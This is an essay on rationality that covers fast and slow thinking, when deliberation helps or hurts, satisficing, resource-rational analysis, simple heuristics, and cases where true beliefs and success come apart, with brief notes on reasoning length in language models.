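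De Neys (2023) admits in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that no deadline or memory task can completely rule out deliberation, because the theory does not specify when deliberation begins. He adds that tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks have typically left the results unchanged. Others question how common correct intuition is. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem with more than 73,000 participants, and they remain unconvinced that most correct answers are intuitive, according to Nick Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. In Byrd's own research, people thought aloud while solving reflection problems, and the share who were right without any sign of reflection ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

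### Logic or a shortcut

Researchers also disagree about how people get a logical problem right at once. They may have a feel for logic, or they may be using a cue that usually accompanies logical validity. Earlier experiments seemed to favor a feel for logic, because people asked to judge only whether a conclusion was believable rated it as more believable if it followed from the premises.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens argue in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) that people are mostly checking whether the parts of an argument match.

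- If the tumor disappears, the cancer is cured. The tumor disappears. So the cancer is cured.
- If the tumor disappears, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumor disappeared.
- If the tumor grows, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumor disappeared.

Only the argument from the tumor's disappearance to the cure is valid. The two arguments from the cure are invalid because the cancer might have been cured in some other way. In these two, the conclusion repeats what the opening sentence says about the tumor when that sentence mentions a disappearing tumor, but not when it mentions a growing one. People with a feel for logic should treat both invalid arguments alike, while people who look for matching parts should prefer the one with the repetition.

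The 202 students in the first experiment seemed to be looking for matching parts. When they judged believability, a match made them about 46 percentage points more likely to accept an invalid argument. The difference between valid and invalid arguments, which also differed in matching, was 48 points. In a second experiment, Ghasemi and colleagues gave 130 students a short course in logic. The course cut the effect of matching on invalid arguments from 93 points to 21 when the students judged validity, but made no reliable difference when they judged believability. Logic did seem to play a small part, because the gap between valid and invalid arguments in the second experiment was 72 points, compared with 55 from matching alone.

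Matching phrases cannot explain correct answers about technicians and boxers, since no conclusion in those problems repeats a premise. In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to estimate probabilities in such problems, sometimes using only the numbers and sometimes only the description. Participants had trouble ignoring either one. When the two conflicted, their estimates followed the instructions less closely, scoring 61 out of 100 on average instead of 83, and took about 7.6 seconds instead of 6.1. The effect on estimates also appeared with 41 other participants and less lopsided groups, such as 700 and 300. So the numbers influenced people even when they were trying to use only the description. However, participants had no deadline, and six seconds leaves time for some deliberation.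 They may also have been drawn to the larger number without thinking about probability.

If we judge thinking by its results, a shortcut is as good as logic wherever the two give the same answer. The shortcut fails in cases like the tumor that disappeared, where the parts match but the conclusion does not follow. A person who relies on matching will repeatedly get such cases wrong, and will feel no more doubt than when the argument is valid.

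### What deliberation adds

The main evidence that deliberation catches errors comes from the cognitive reflection test, which Frederick introduced in 2005. Its questions have a wrong answer that comes to mind easily, and the best known is the bat-and-ball problem. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post, cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32 percent of participants solved it. *Slower is not always better*, a study of response times, found that correct answers took longer than the tempting wrong answer, 10 cents. But a slow correct answer does not always mean that the person corrected an error, because they may have worked it out without ever thinking of 10 cents.

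In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave eight such questions to 4,407 people. One question was how much a hammer costs if a drill and a hammer cost $330 together and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. The answer is $15, but 67 percent said $30. On average, participants answered 2.7 of the eight questions correctly. Later in the session, they learned which of their answers were wrong and had an unexpected chance to change them. The average rose to 3.9, which means they corrected a little under a quarter of their errors.

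These corrections show that people could solve some of the problems they got wrong but had not noticed that they needed to try harder. They do not show that reflection alone would have had the same effect. Participants knew which answers to reconsider, whereas a person reflecting alone has to find them. Participants also went back only to their wrong answers, so they could not change right answers to wrong ones, as some did in the two-answer experiments. Most of the errors went uncorrected. Some people may have lacked the mathematics, and others may not have made the effort. In Meyer and Frederick's earlier studies, nearly half of online participants stuck to 10 cents even after being told that it was wrong.

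The 2024 study also addressed a dispute about what the reflection test measures. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that it was only a mathematics test, and they designed the study with Meyer, Frederick and Kahneman, who disagreed. All participants also took a test of eight mathematics questions that were similarly difficult but had no tempting wrong answer. This second test better predicted skill with numbers, but the reflection test better predicted everything else, including performance on trick questions without mathematics, belief in the paranormal, and choices about risk and delayed rewards. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the reflection test measures a tendency to reflect as well as mathematical ability.

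Even so, a link between reflection and certain choices does not make those choices more rational. People with high scores more often wait for a larger reward, but someone who takes a smaller one now may care more about the present. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) points out that such a link also does not show that a less reflective person would do better by slowing down. Education, for example, might make people both more reflective and better informed.

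Lawson and colleagues tested the advice to slow down on 1,706 people, using problems that most people find misleading. One describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Earlier experiments had usually compared people who were rushing with people who were taking their time, so they could not show whether rushing hurt or slowing down helped. Lawson and colleagues added a group that worked at its own pace. People told to think fast clearly did worse than this group, while people told to think slowly did at most slightly better. According to De Neys, people under constraints such as time pressure still got 52 percent of problems right, compared with 62 percent without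 them.

Slowing down may help so little because it doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Someone who knows that a combination of two claims can't be more probable than either claim alone might remember this after a moment's thought about Linda. Without that knowledge, they may use the extra time to compare her more carefully with a stereotype and become more confident in the wrong answer.

Deliberation seems more useful in other tasks, where people have all the information they need. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw what four experts predicted and how often each expert had been right before. Those told to reflect chose the better-supported stock more often than those told to decide quickly and intuitively. Yet the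 same model of how people combine evidence best fitted most participants in both groups. Deliberation may therefore have helped people check their reading of the evidence without changing how they weighed it.

Deliberation can also help people explain an answer they would have reached anyway. *System 2 and Cognitive transparency* (Beauvais, 2024) reports three studies that asked about 300 people to justify their answers. In two of the three tasks, people who answered correctly after deliberating gave a sound justification more often than people who answered correctly under time pressure. Such justifications have some practical value even if accuracy is the same, because they let others check the reasoning.

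### When explaining a judgment makes it worse

The reflection problems were chosen because intuition tends to fail on them. Psychologists have also looked for tasks on which analysis does harm. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked between 1st and 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with those of the experts, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

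Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people don't fully know what causes their preferences. When they have to give reasons, they mention what is easy to put into words, such as whether a jam is chunky, and then change their opinion to fit what they said.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste. If a student enjoys the jam that came 32nd, buying it achieves what that student values. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the participants' own satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and a few weeks later those who had analyzed their reasons before choosing were less happy with their posters than those who had not. Explaining such choices can therefore make people worse at getting what they want. But the finding concerns only one kind of deliberation, and a student who compared the posters for longer without having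 to defend a choice might have done well.

Putting things into words can also interfere with memory. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and then asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who did were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup later, an effect now known as verbal overshadowing. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and confirmed the effect, but its size depended heavily on timing. The difference was only 4 points when people wrote the description right after the video, but 16 when they wrote it 20 minutes later, just before the lineup.

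Language models can show a similar pattern. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on six tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. They compared direct answers with "chain-of-thought" answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning first. Chain-of-thought caused large drops in accuracy on three tasks: learning an artificial grammar from examples, recognizing faces and learning categories with exceptions. Results on the other three were mixed. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, from GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, to OpenAI's o1-preview, which does. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because these are different models. Both date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

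### Leaving a choice to the unconscious

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the much bolder claim in *Science* that people should deliberate about simple choices and leave complex ones to unconscious thought. Participants read about four imaginary cars, one of which had more good features than the others. Half then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the other half solved anagrams. With four facts about each car, the group that deliberated did slightly better. With twelve facts, about 60 percent of the anagram group chose the best car, while only about a quarter of the group that deliberated did, no better than picking at random.

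In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 399 people and found no advantage for those who had been distracted. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the apparent benefit came mainly from small, unreliable ones.

The original comparison was also flawed. As Lawson and colleagues recount, John Payne and colleagues showed in 2008 that such experiments had made the conscious thinkers spend far longer on the decision than they normally would. When Payne's team let people decide at their own pace, they did just as well as people who had been distracted. Lawson's team found the same problem in studies of slow thinking. Experiments that force people to think for much more or less time than they normally would provide little evidence of how well they would do if they could stop when they were ready.

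### When to trust an expert's intuition

None of the participants in these experiments had years of experience with the task. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must provide reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

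Chess meets both conditions, which is why a master can often see a good move at a glance. Some medical work does too. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection before blood tests confirmed it, sometimes without being able to say how they knew. Long-term political forecasting and stock picking fail the condition of regularity. People can practice them for decades but may have little to learn, because the cues they rely on have no stable connection with the results.

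Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. His predictions kept coming true, which made his intuition look excellent.

Confidence doesn't show that these conditions are met, since people who have learned no real regularities also feel sure of their judgments. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise asking about the environment and the expert's history instead. The reliability of an expert's intuition can differ between parts of the same job. An auditor may have good intuitions about unpaid invoices, where errors come to light, but poor ones about fraud, which often goes undiscovered.

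Deliberation is not necessarily better where the conditions fail. When only weak cues are available, an expert who thinks hard about each case may weigh them differently each time, and a simple statistical formula often does better because it weighs them consistently. On Evans and Stanovich's account of benign environments, skilled intuition can also fail once other people learn to exploit it. For example, a poker player who reads opponents well may lose to someone who has worked out which signals that player looks for.

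### The Straw Vulcan and the place of emotion

Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* combines slow, careful thought with a lack of emotion, and many people see him as a model of rationality. In a 2011 talk, the writer Julia Galef argued that he is a "Straw Vulcan", a caricature that makes rationality look foolish. She said such characters make five mistakes: they expect other people to behave rationally, refuse to decide until they have all the information, never rely on intuition, think that rational people have no emotions, and value only things that can be counted, such as money or efficiency.

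In one episode she uses as an example, Spock and his crew are stranded on a planet with hostile creatures. Spock tries to frighten the creatures away with a show of force, but they become angry and attack, and he complains that they are unpredictable. A person with accurate beliefs about the creatures would have expected their anger. Spock's mistake was a failure of epistemic rationality, and paying more attention to emotion would have helped him avoid it.

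Emotions also seem to help people make decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes patients with damage to the front of the brain who could reason well but showed little emotion and often made bad choices. When Damasio offered one of them two dates for an appointment, the man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. He could deliberate easily, but nothing prompted him to stop. Brain damage can affect several abilities at once, so a case like this cannot prove that a lack of emotion caused the indecision.

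Some emotions do lead people astray, so a theory of rationality needs a way to tell which ones. In *Feeling Rational* (2007), Yudkowsky proposes judging a feeling by the belief behind it. Someone who stays calm as a hot iron approaches their face because they believe it is cool is making a mistake, and so is someone who fears a cool iron because they believe it is hot. Grief at a friend's death, however intense, is rational if the friend has really died. Yudkowsky adds that the problem lies in the thinking that produced the mistaken belief. A hiker who has good reason to think a dark shape at dusk is a bear is therefore not irrational to be afraid, even if it turns out to be a bush.

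An obvious objection is that feelings do not always follow beliefs. David Hume described a man hung from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles even though he knows the iron will hold him. His belief about the cage is accurate, so nothing seems wrong on Yudkowsky's test, yet his fear looks like a standard example of irrational fear. One could say that part of him believes he will fall, but he would sincerely deny it and bet heavily on the cage holding.

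A defender of the test could compare the fear directly with the man's credences. If he is almost certain that he is safe, strong fear does not fit what he believes, whatever caused it. The comparison must account for how bad a fall would be as well as how likely it is, since a small chance of death can justify more fear than a large chance of a bruise. Whether he should try to get rid of the fear is a separate question. If he repairs towers for a living, the fear might make his hands shake, or it might make him check his harness every morning.

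## How much thinking is worth its cost

On the effectiveness view, thinking is an action that can improve a decision but uses time and attention that could have gone to something else. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, imagines a shopper choosing from a shelf of artisanal vinegars. Finding the best bottle might take half an hour, but almost any affordable one with the right flavor would do. A shopper who spends the half hour may get a better vinegar but still have made a poor decision about how to use the time.

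### The value of a further step

The value of a further step of thought is the expected improvement in the decision minus what the person gives up by thinking for longer. Both are measured in utility so that one can be subtracted from the other.

Suppose someone has to answer a yes-or-no question, and a right answer is worth 10 to them. Each hunch they have is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. They decide in advance how many hunches to consult and go with the majority. With three hunches, they are right 78.4 percent of the time, which is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441).

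| Hunches | Chance of being right | Value before costs | Value at 0.30 a hunch | Value at 0.50 a hunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7.00 | 6.70 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 7.84 | 6.94 | 6.34 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 8.37 | 6.87 | 5.87 |

Three hunches are best at the lower price and one is best at the higher price. Five hunches give a more accurate answer than one or three but are not the best choice at either price. The best number depends as much on the value of a right answer as on the price. At 0.50 a hunch, it rises from 1 to 15 if a right answer is worth 100 instead of 10.

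The gain depends on the hunches being independent. If someone's second and third hunches only repeat the first, forming them takes more time without improving accuracy.

Judging each step by itself is also risky. A second hunch adds nothing on its own, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, which leaves the person with an even chance. Someone who asks only whether the next hunch is worth 0.30 will therefore stop at one, although the next two together add 0.84 and cost 0.60. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe this as a general difficulty, since the benefit of one mental step depends on which steps follow. They report that a model in which people consider only the immediate benefit correctly predicted people's imperfect search for information in a simple choice task.

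A person who decides when to stop as they go does better than one who fixes the number of hunches in advance. Suppose they continue until one answer is two hunches ahead. Two hunches agree 58 percent of the time (0.49 + 0.09), and when they agree, they are right 84.5 percent of the time (0.49 / 0.58). When they disagree, the person starts over. This takes about 3.4 hunches on average and is worth 7.41 at the lower price and 6.72 at the higher one, more than any fixed number of hunches at either price.

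Psychologists use a similar rule, the drift-diffusion model, to describe quick perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the model, a person gathers evidence for each side until the difference reaches a threshold, and then decides. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out which threshold earns the most reward per unit of time. People in such experiments gather more evidence than that threshold requires, so the common complaint that people think too little does not apply to every kind of decision.

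### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, Simon proposed that people with limited time should often take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Thorstad gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. They want one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with breakfast. They look at rooms one at a time and book the first that meets all four conditions.

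The method is quick, but it can miss good rooms. The searcher treats a $149 room and a $100 room alike, ignores everything outside the four conditions, and never lets a strength make up for a weakness. They might reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and book a barely adequate one at $149.

Satisficing can nevertheless be the best method when searching uses resources. Suppose the searcher values rooms from 0 to 10, every value is equally likely, and looking at another room subtracts 0.2 from the total. If they have found a room worth 8, the next has a 1 in 5 chance of being better, and a better room would be worth 9 on average. The expected gain from looking is one fifth of 1, or 0.2, which equals the amount subtracted. The best rule is therefore to take the first room worth at least 8. If each look subtracts 0.8, the standard falls to 6. Andrew Caplin and colleagues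 proved a result of this kind for certain decisions in which getting information uses resources, provided that people adjust their standard to the situation.

The calculation works because the searcher knows how good the available rooms tend to be. A traveler new to the city does not know whether rooms worth 8 are common or rare, so they cannot work out where to set the standard.

### Resource-rational analysis

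Lieder and Griffiths apply the same reasoning to ways of thinking in general. They define the best method for a given person and situation as the one that maximizes the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the time and mental resources used. The comparison covers only methods that a human brain can carry out, so it excludes a method that would give perfect answers but needs more memory than any person has.

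Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, point out that researchers still disagree about whether such limits should affect what counts as rational. Anyone who judges ways of thinking by their results has a good reason to consider these limits, because a method nobody can follow has no results. But this doesn't mean quick methods are always best. Lieder and Griffiths say that thousands of hours of thought about astrophysics can be a good use of resources for someone who values that knowledge above everything else.

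Resource-rational analysis is mainly a way to discover how people think. Researchers describe the problem a person has to solve, make assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each one takes, and calculate the best method. They then compare its predictions with what people do and revise the assumptions if the two differ.

One of the biases they have reinterpreted in this way is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting point. Someone guessing the boiling point of water on top of Mount Everest may start from 100°C, the figure at sea level, and adjust downward. People usually stop too early, and the traditional explanation is that they don't think enough. But suppose the first guess is 30 degrees too high and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The error falls to 15 degrees, then 7.5, then 3.75, and soon another adjustment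 isn't worth the time. Whenever the person stops, the estimate is still too close to the starting point. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects are consistent with people making about the number of adjustments that best balances speed against accuracy.

Edward Vul and colleagues offered a similar explanation for Simon's guessing experiment, where 70 percent of the symbols were X and people guessed X about 70 percent of the time. People would produce this pattern if they imagined the next symbol once and predicted whatever came to mind. Imagining it three times and going with the majority would raise their accuracy only from 58 to 61 percent. Vul and colleagues calculated that imagining the symbol just once earns the most reward over time if acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. In line with this account, people move toward always choosing the likelier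 option as the money at stake increases.

This explanation is less convincing than the one for anchoring. Someone who has noticed that X is more common can predict X every time, which takes no imagining and is right more often. Taking one sample is best only among methods that rely on samples, so the argument needs evidence that people have no easy alternative.

Lieder and Griffiths also don't claim that people always think as well as their limits allow. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, and their individual steps matched the best strategy about 55 percent of the time. Such figures are more informative than a verdict that people are "rational" or "irrational" because they measure how much people could still improve.

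### Simple rules that beat complicated ones

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer leads a rival research program on "fast-and-frugal" heuristics, simple rules that use only a small part of the available information. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) describes the program as a reaction to two earlier bodies of research. The first found that people naturally use simple rules but that these are often unreliable. The second found that simple statistical formulas, which people do not naturally use, predict about as well as ideal methods. Researchers in Gigerenzer's program combine the optimistic finding from each, arguing that people naturally use simple rules and that those rules work well.

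If that is right, thinking less can improve accuracy as well as save effort. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that under uncertainty a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses more information. For example, experienced managers often predict that customers who have bought nothing for nine months will not buy again. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared this rule with a complex statistical model that used the same information and more, and the managers' rule predicted better.

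Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a larger contest in 1999. They used 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two high schools has the higher dropout rate. The competitors included take-the-best, which relies on the first clue to favor either option, and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight and adds them up. They trained each method on half of the cases in a data set and tested its predictions on the other half. On the training cases, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On the new cases, take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time and regression 68 percent. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, against 7.7 for regression.

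Regression lost its lead because a method with many adjustable weights fits chance patterns in the data as well as real ones. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts: the square of the bias (how far the method is off on average), the variance (how much its predictions change from one sample of data to another) and random noise. Leaving out noise, a method that is always off by 1 has an average squared error of 1, so it predicts better than a method that is right on average but has a variance of 4, and therefore an error of 4. Variance shrinks with more data, so a simple rule's advantage can disappear in very large samples. Gigerenzer expects accuracy to rise with more information up to a point and then fall.

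Simple rules also have less bias than one might expect. If four clues deserve weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the first outweighs the other three combined, so a person who decides by the first clue alone gets the same answer as one who adds up all four. The answers also match if one option is at least as good on every clue and better on one. Özgür Şimşek checked how often at least one of these conditions, or a third with the same effect, held in 51 data sets from fields including medicine, business and biology. In half of the data sets, this was true for at least 90 percent of the comparisons between two options. When Şimşek reduced every clue to a yes or no, the figure rose to 97 percent.

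### Whether there is an optimum to compute

Lieder and Griffiths accept that simple rules can outperform complex ones, and even describe their own standard as a version of Gigerenzer's. The two programs disagree about whether there is always a best amount of thinking, given the time and effort it takes, and whether simple rules succeed by coming close to it.

Gigerenzer starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's view that his own theory of rational choice applies to "small worlds", where a person can list everything that might happen and what would follow from each action. A lottery is a small world. Savage gave chess and planning a picnic as examples that fall outside the theory. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any person or machine to check. A picnic has no complete list of possibilities, since something nobody thought of may happen. Calculating the best amount of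 thought requires knowing the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Gigerenzer concludes that where people don't know these, there is no optimum to compute, and it is sensible to test rules against one another on new cases instead.

In chess, a best move exists even if nobody can find it, and for any given computer, some program plays at least as well as every other program it could run. Resource-rational analysis is about finding the best method under limits like the computer's, so chess is no objection to its standard, although that method may itself be too hard to find. The picnic example is a more serious challenge to that standard.

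Lieder and Griffiths answer that a person should choose the method that performs best on average across all the environments that fit what they know, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The traveler in an unfamiliar city would consider cities where good rooms are common and cities where they are rare. This still requires a list of possible environments and some idea of how likely each is, which Gigerenzer says people often lack. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers have so far discovered and taught optimal rules only in laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure. They also say, and Gigerenzer would presumably agree, that the final test of such a rule is how well people do when they use it in the real world.

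Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tries to reconcile the two sides by proving that stopping after a few clues can be optimal for someone who is unsure how reliable their own evidence is. Under some further conditions, the optimal method gives exactly the same answers as take-the-best. The proof assumes that there is a penalty for becoming committed to a view of one's own reliability, and that a person can assign probabilities to different levels of reliability. Bogdan says this covers only one kind of uncertainty, so the picnic remains a problem.

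Bogdan also tested the idea on seven AI language models by instructing them to reason at different lengths. On questions with this kind of uncertainty, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. It caused no such drop on comparison questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in the middle-sized and larger open models and was absent or reversed in the two weakest. Dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the size of the drop depends partly on how one scores them.

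### The regress problem

An older objection to any theory that counts the time and effort of thinking is that it leads to an infinite regress. Thorstad illustrates it with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick a figure now or think about it first, so they also have to decide how to think. They could choose a way of thinking now or compare several first, which is a third decision, and so on. If a decision is rational only when a rational decision about how to make it came first, nobody can ever start deciding rationally.

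Lieder and Griffiths reject that condition. A way of thinking can make good use of limited time even if nobody has calculated that it does. People get most of their rules from evolution, experience and one another. For example, a shopper who has learned to ask three friends before an expensive purchase benefits because a majority is usually more reliable than one person, even if the shopper has never worked out the probabilities. People choose between rules by using further rules, which are also imperfect. Even a person who makes the best use of limited resources will therefore sometimes act on impulse and sometimes think for too long. Their habits should be judged by how well they work across all the situations that person meets.

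Others have tried to end the infinite series. Barton Lipman and other theorists treat it as a single problem and try to solve it as a whole. Thorstad replies that such a complex problem has little to do with the ones people face. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for a decision that is good enough. Thorstad doubts that this helps, because a person who wants to satisfice has to set a standard and choose where to look first, and both can take thought.

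Thorstad's solution is to judge each level separately. A hotel booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and a method of choosing hotels is rational if no other method has higher expected utility after accounting for the effort it takes. The person who turned down the $100 room may therefore have used a rational method but made an irrational booking. Simon's procedural rationality does not allow this combination, because it counts the result of appropriate deliberation as rational. On Thorstad's account, a person faces only the first few levels, and the rational response to a question twelve levels up is probably to ignore it.

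This removes the worry that no decision can be rational, but people still need a way to tell when to stop deliberating. Thorstad mentions research suggesting that they rely on feelings that arise while thinking. For example, a sense that something doesn't make sense can prompt them to look again without analyzing whether doing so is worthwhile.

### Whether any behavior can be called optimal

The other main objection is that researchers can make almost any behavior look optimal by choosing the right costs. In the example with hunches, the first hunch adds 2 to what a coin toss would achieve. The next two together add 0.84, or 0.42 per hunch, and the two after that add about 0.26 per hunch. Stopping at one is therefore best if a hunch costs between 0.42 and 2, and stopping at three is best if it costs between 0.26 and 0.42. An observer who sees only where a person stopped can find a cost that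 justifies any odd number of hunches.

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raised this worry in a reply to Lieder and Griffiths. They noted that researchers assume a shortage of time in one study, of memory in another and of attention in a third, and warned that this freedom makes it easy to invent explanations to fit the facts. They preferred a single limit for every task, the amount of information a mental system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths answered that some limits are distinct, such as a lack of time and a small working memory. They agreed that costs need independent support, and recommended measuring them separately or testing whether costs estimated from one set of results predict another.

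The example shows how such a test could work. Suppose someone always stops at one hunch, whether a right answer is worth 10 or 100. With 100 at stake, stopping there is best only if a hunch costs at least 4.20. But with 10 at stake, a hunch adds only 2, so it is not worth having at that cost. No single cost makes both choices optimal, so a researcher who holds the cost fixed can find that this person is thinking too much or too little.

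Researchers often have no separate measurement of the costs of thinking, so they estimate those costs from the behavior they want to explain. Lieder and Griffiths admit that this can make their models hard to refute. A close fit shows that people could be making the best use of their time, but a model with different costs might fit inefficient thinkers just as well.

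## When true beliefs and success come apart

Accurate beliefs usually help people get what they want. The person in the umbrella example expects 7 units of utility from carrying the umbrella. If they could learn for free whether it will rain, they would carry it only on wet days and expect 8.8 (0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10). On average, free information can't make a choice worse for someone who uses it well, because they can ignore it.

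Beliefs guide choices, but they also affect people's health, their enjoyment and how others treat them, so people are sometimes better off with a false belief than a true one. In these cases, the two standards in Yudkowsky's definition, accuracy and achievement, seem to conflict. Much of the conflict disappears if we judge the belief separately from the act of bringing it about.

### False beliefs that help

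Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of recovery if she is certain she will die, and each 0.1 she adds to her credence in recovery raises that chance by one percentage point. With a credence of 0.9, her chance is 29 percent. Her confidence improves her chance but is far too high to be accurate. The only credence that matches her chance is about 0.22.

If recovery is worth 100 units of utility to her, raising her confidence from 0.22 to 0.9 adds almost 7 units of expected utility. That gives her a reason to become more confident, but it is not evidence that she will probably recover. She also has to consider the other effects of confidence, since a patient who feels sure of recovery might put off writing a will or refuse a risky treatment that is worth trying.

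Some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If a nervous speaker will do well when she expects to and badly when she doesn't, she can be both confident and accurate, so she doesn't have to choose between believing the truth and succeeding.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. Paying may be instrumentally rational if it spares him months of dread. The belief is not epistemically rational, because being hypnotized into believing what one wants is not a reliable way to reach the truth.

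Parfit points out that the man could not keep the belief if he remembered where it came from, so the hypnotist must also make him forget. This adds a risk, because if doctors discover a treatment for his disease, he will see no reason to ask for it. Before the hypnosis, he needed accurate beliefs about his illness and about hypnosis to judge whether the bargain was good.

Pascal's wager has the same structure. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that someone who believes in God gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses little otherwise. Any credence above 0 in God's existence, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives infinite expected utility. Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, so he advised doubters to take holy water and attend mass until belief followed. One objection is that a different god might reward honest doubt, in which case the same calculation favors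 doubting. Even if the argument works, it gives people a reason to go to mass without providing any evidence that God exists.

In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002), Thomas Kelly examines beliefs that people deliberately bring about and argues that the lessons also apply to regret, desire and fear. For example, a prize for fearing a harmless spider would give someone a reason to work up fear, but it would not make the spider dangerous.

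A belief about rationality can also be useful but false. The philosopher David Gauthier imagined a demon that rewards people for holding certain beliefs about what is rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie. People would then have a good practical reason to acquire this belief, but it would still be false. Parfit adds that one person might benefit from a belief and another from its opposite, though the two beliefs cannot both be true.

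### Truths not worth having

Someone about to watch a murder mystery usually doesn't want to know how it ends. Reading a summary would make their beliefs more accurate but reduce their enjoyment, so avoiding the summary is instrumentally rational. It isn't epistemically irrational, since nobody has to investigate every question.

Now suppose a friend who has seen the film blurts out that the butler did it. The viewer would rather not have heard this, but it would be irrational to keep giving each of the six suspects a credence of 1/6.

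This case is a problem for epistemic instrumentalism, which tries to reduce the two standards to one. *A Philosophical Examination of the Instrumental Conception of the Epistemic Rationality* (Bondy, 2012) defines the view as the claim that beliefs are epistemically rational insofar as they promote an epistemic goal, such as believing what is true. W. V. Quine similarly compared the study of how people should form beliefs to engineering, with truth as its goal. The view is attractive because it explains why people should follow evidence without appealing to any special authority. On this view, people should follow evidence because they want the truth and following evidence is the best way to get it.

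In a 2003 critique, Kelly objected that reasons for belief do not depend on a person's goals in the way this view requires. If they did, someone with no interest in a question would have no reason to believe the answer, however strong the evidence. The viewer actively wants not to know the ending, yet still has a reason to believe the friend. Two people with the same evidence and different goals also seem to have the same reason to believe what it supports, though they may have reasons to act differently.

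Instrumentalists could reply that people have a general goal of believing truths because they cannot predict which ones they will need, but this viewer specifically wants not to know this one. A better reply is that goals justify rules for forming beliefs rather than individual beliefs. A habit of ignoring unwelcome evidence is hard to confine to films, so people do better with a rule of always following the evidence. This explains most cases, but it doesn't cover someone who could reliably ignore evidence about film endings and nothing else. That person would be happier making the exception, but their belief about the butler would still be irrational.

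Another reply is that the relevant goals belong to communities, whose members rely on one another for information. Its defenders have to explain why evidence would still count on a question that the whole community wanted to leave unanswered.

In *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, Kopec (2018) argues that epistemic rationality is practical rationality in pursuit of several epistemic goals. Kopec also answers Selim Berker's objection that views of this type allow people to trade one belief for others. Suppose a scientist can win a grant only by coming to believe something that her evidence contradicts, and the grant would let her discover a hundred truths. If only the number of truths she ends up with matters, the false belief is epistemically rational. It seems more accurate to say that she has a good reason to acquire an irrational belief.

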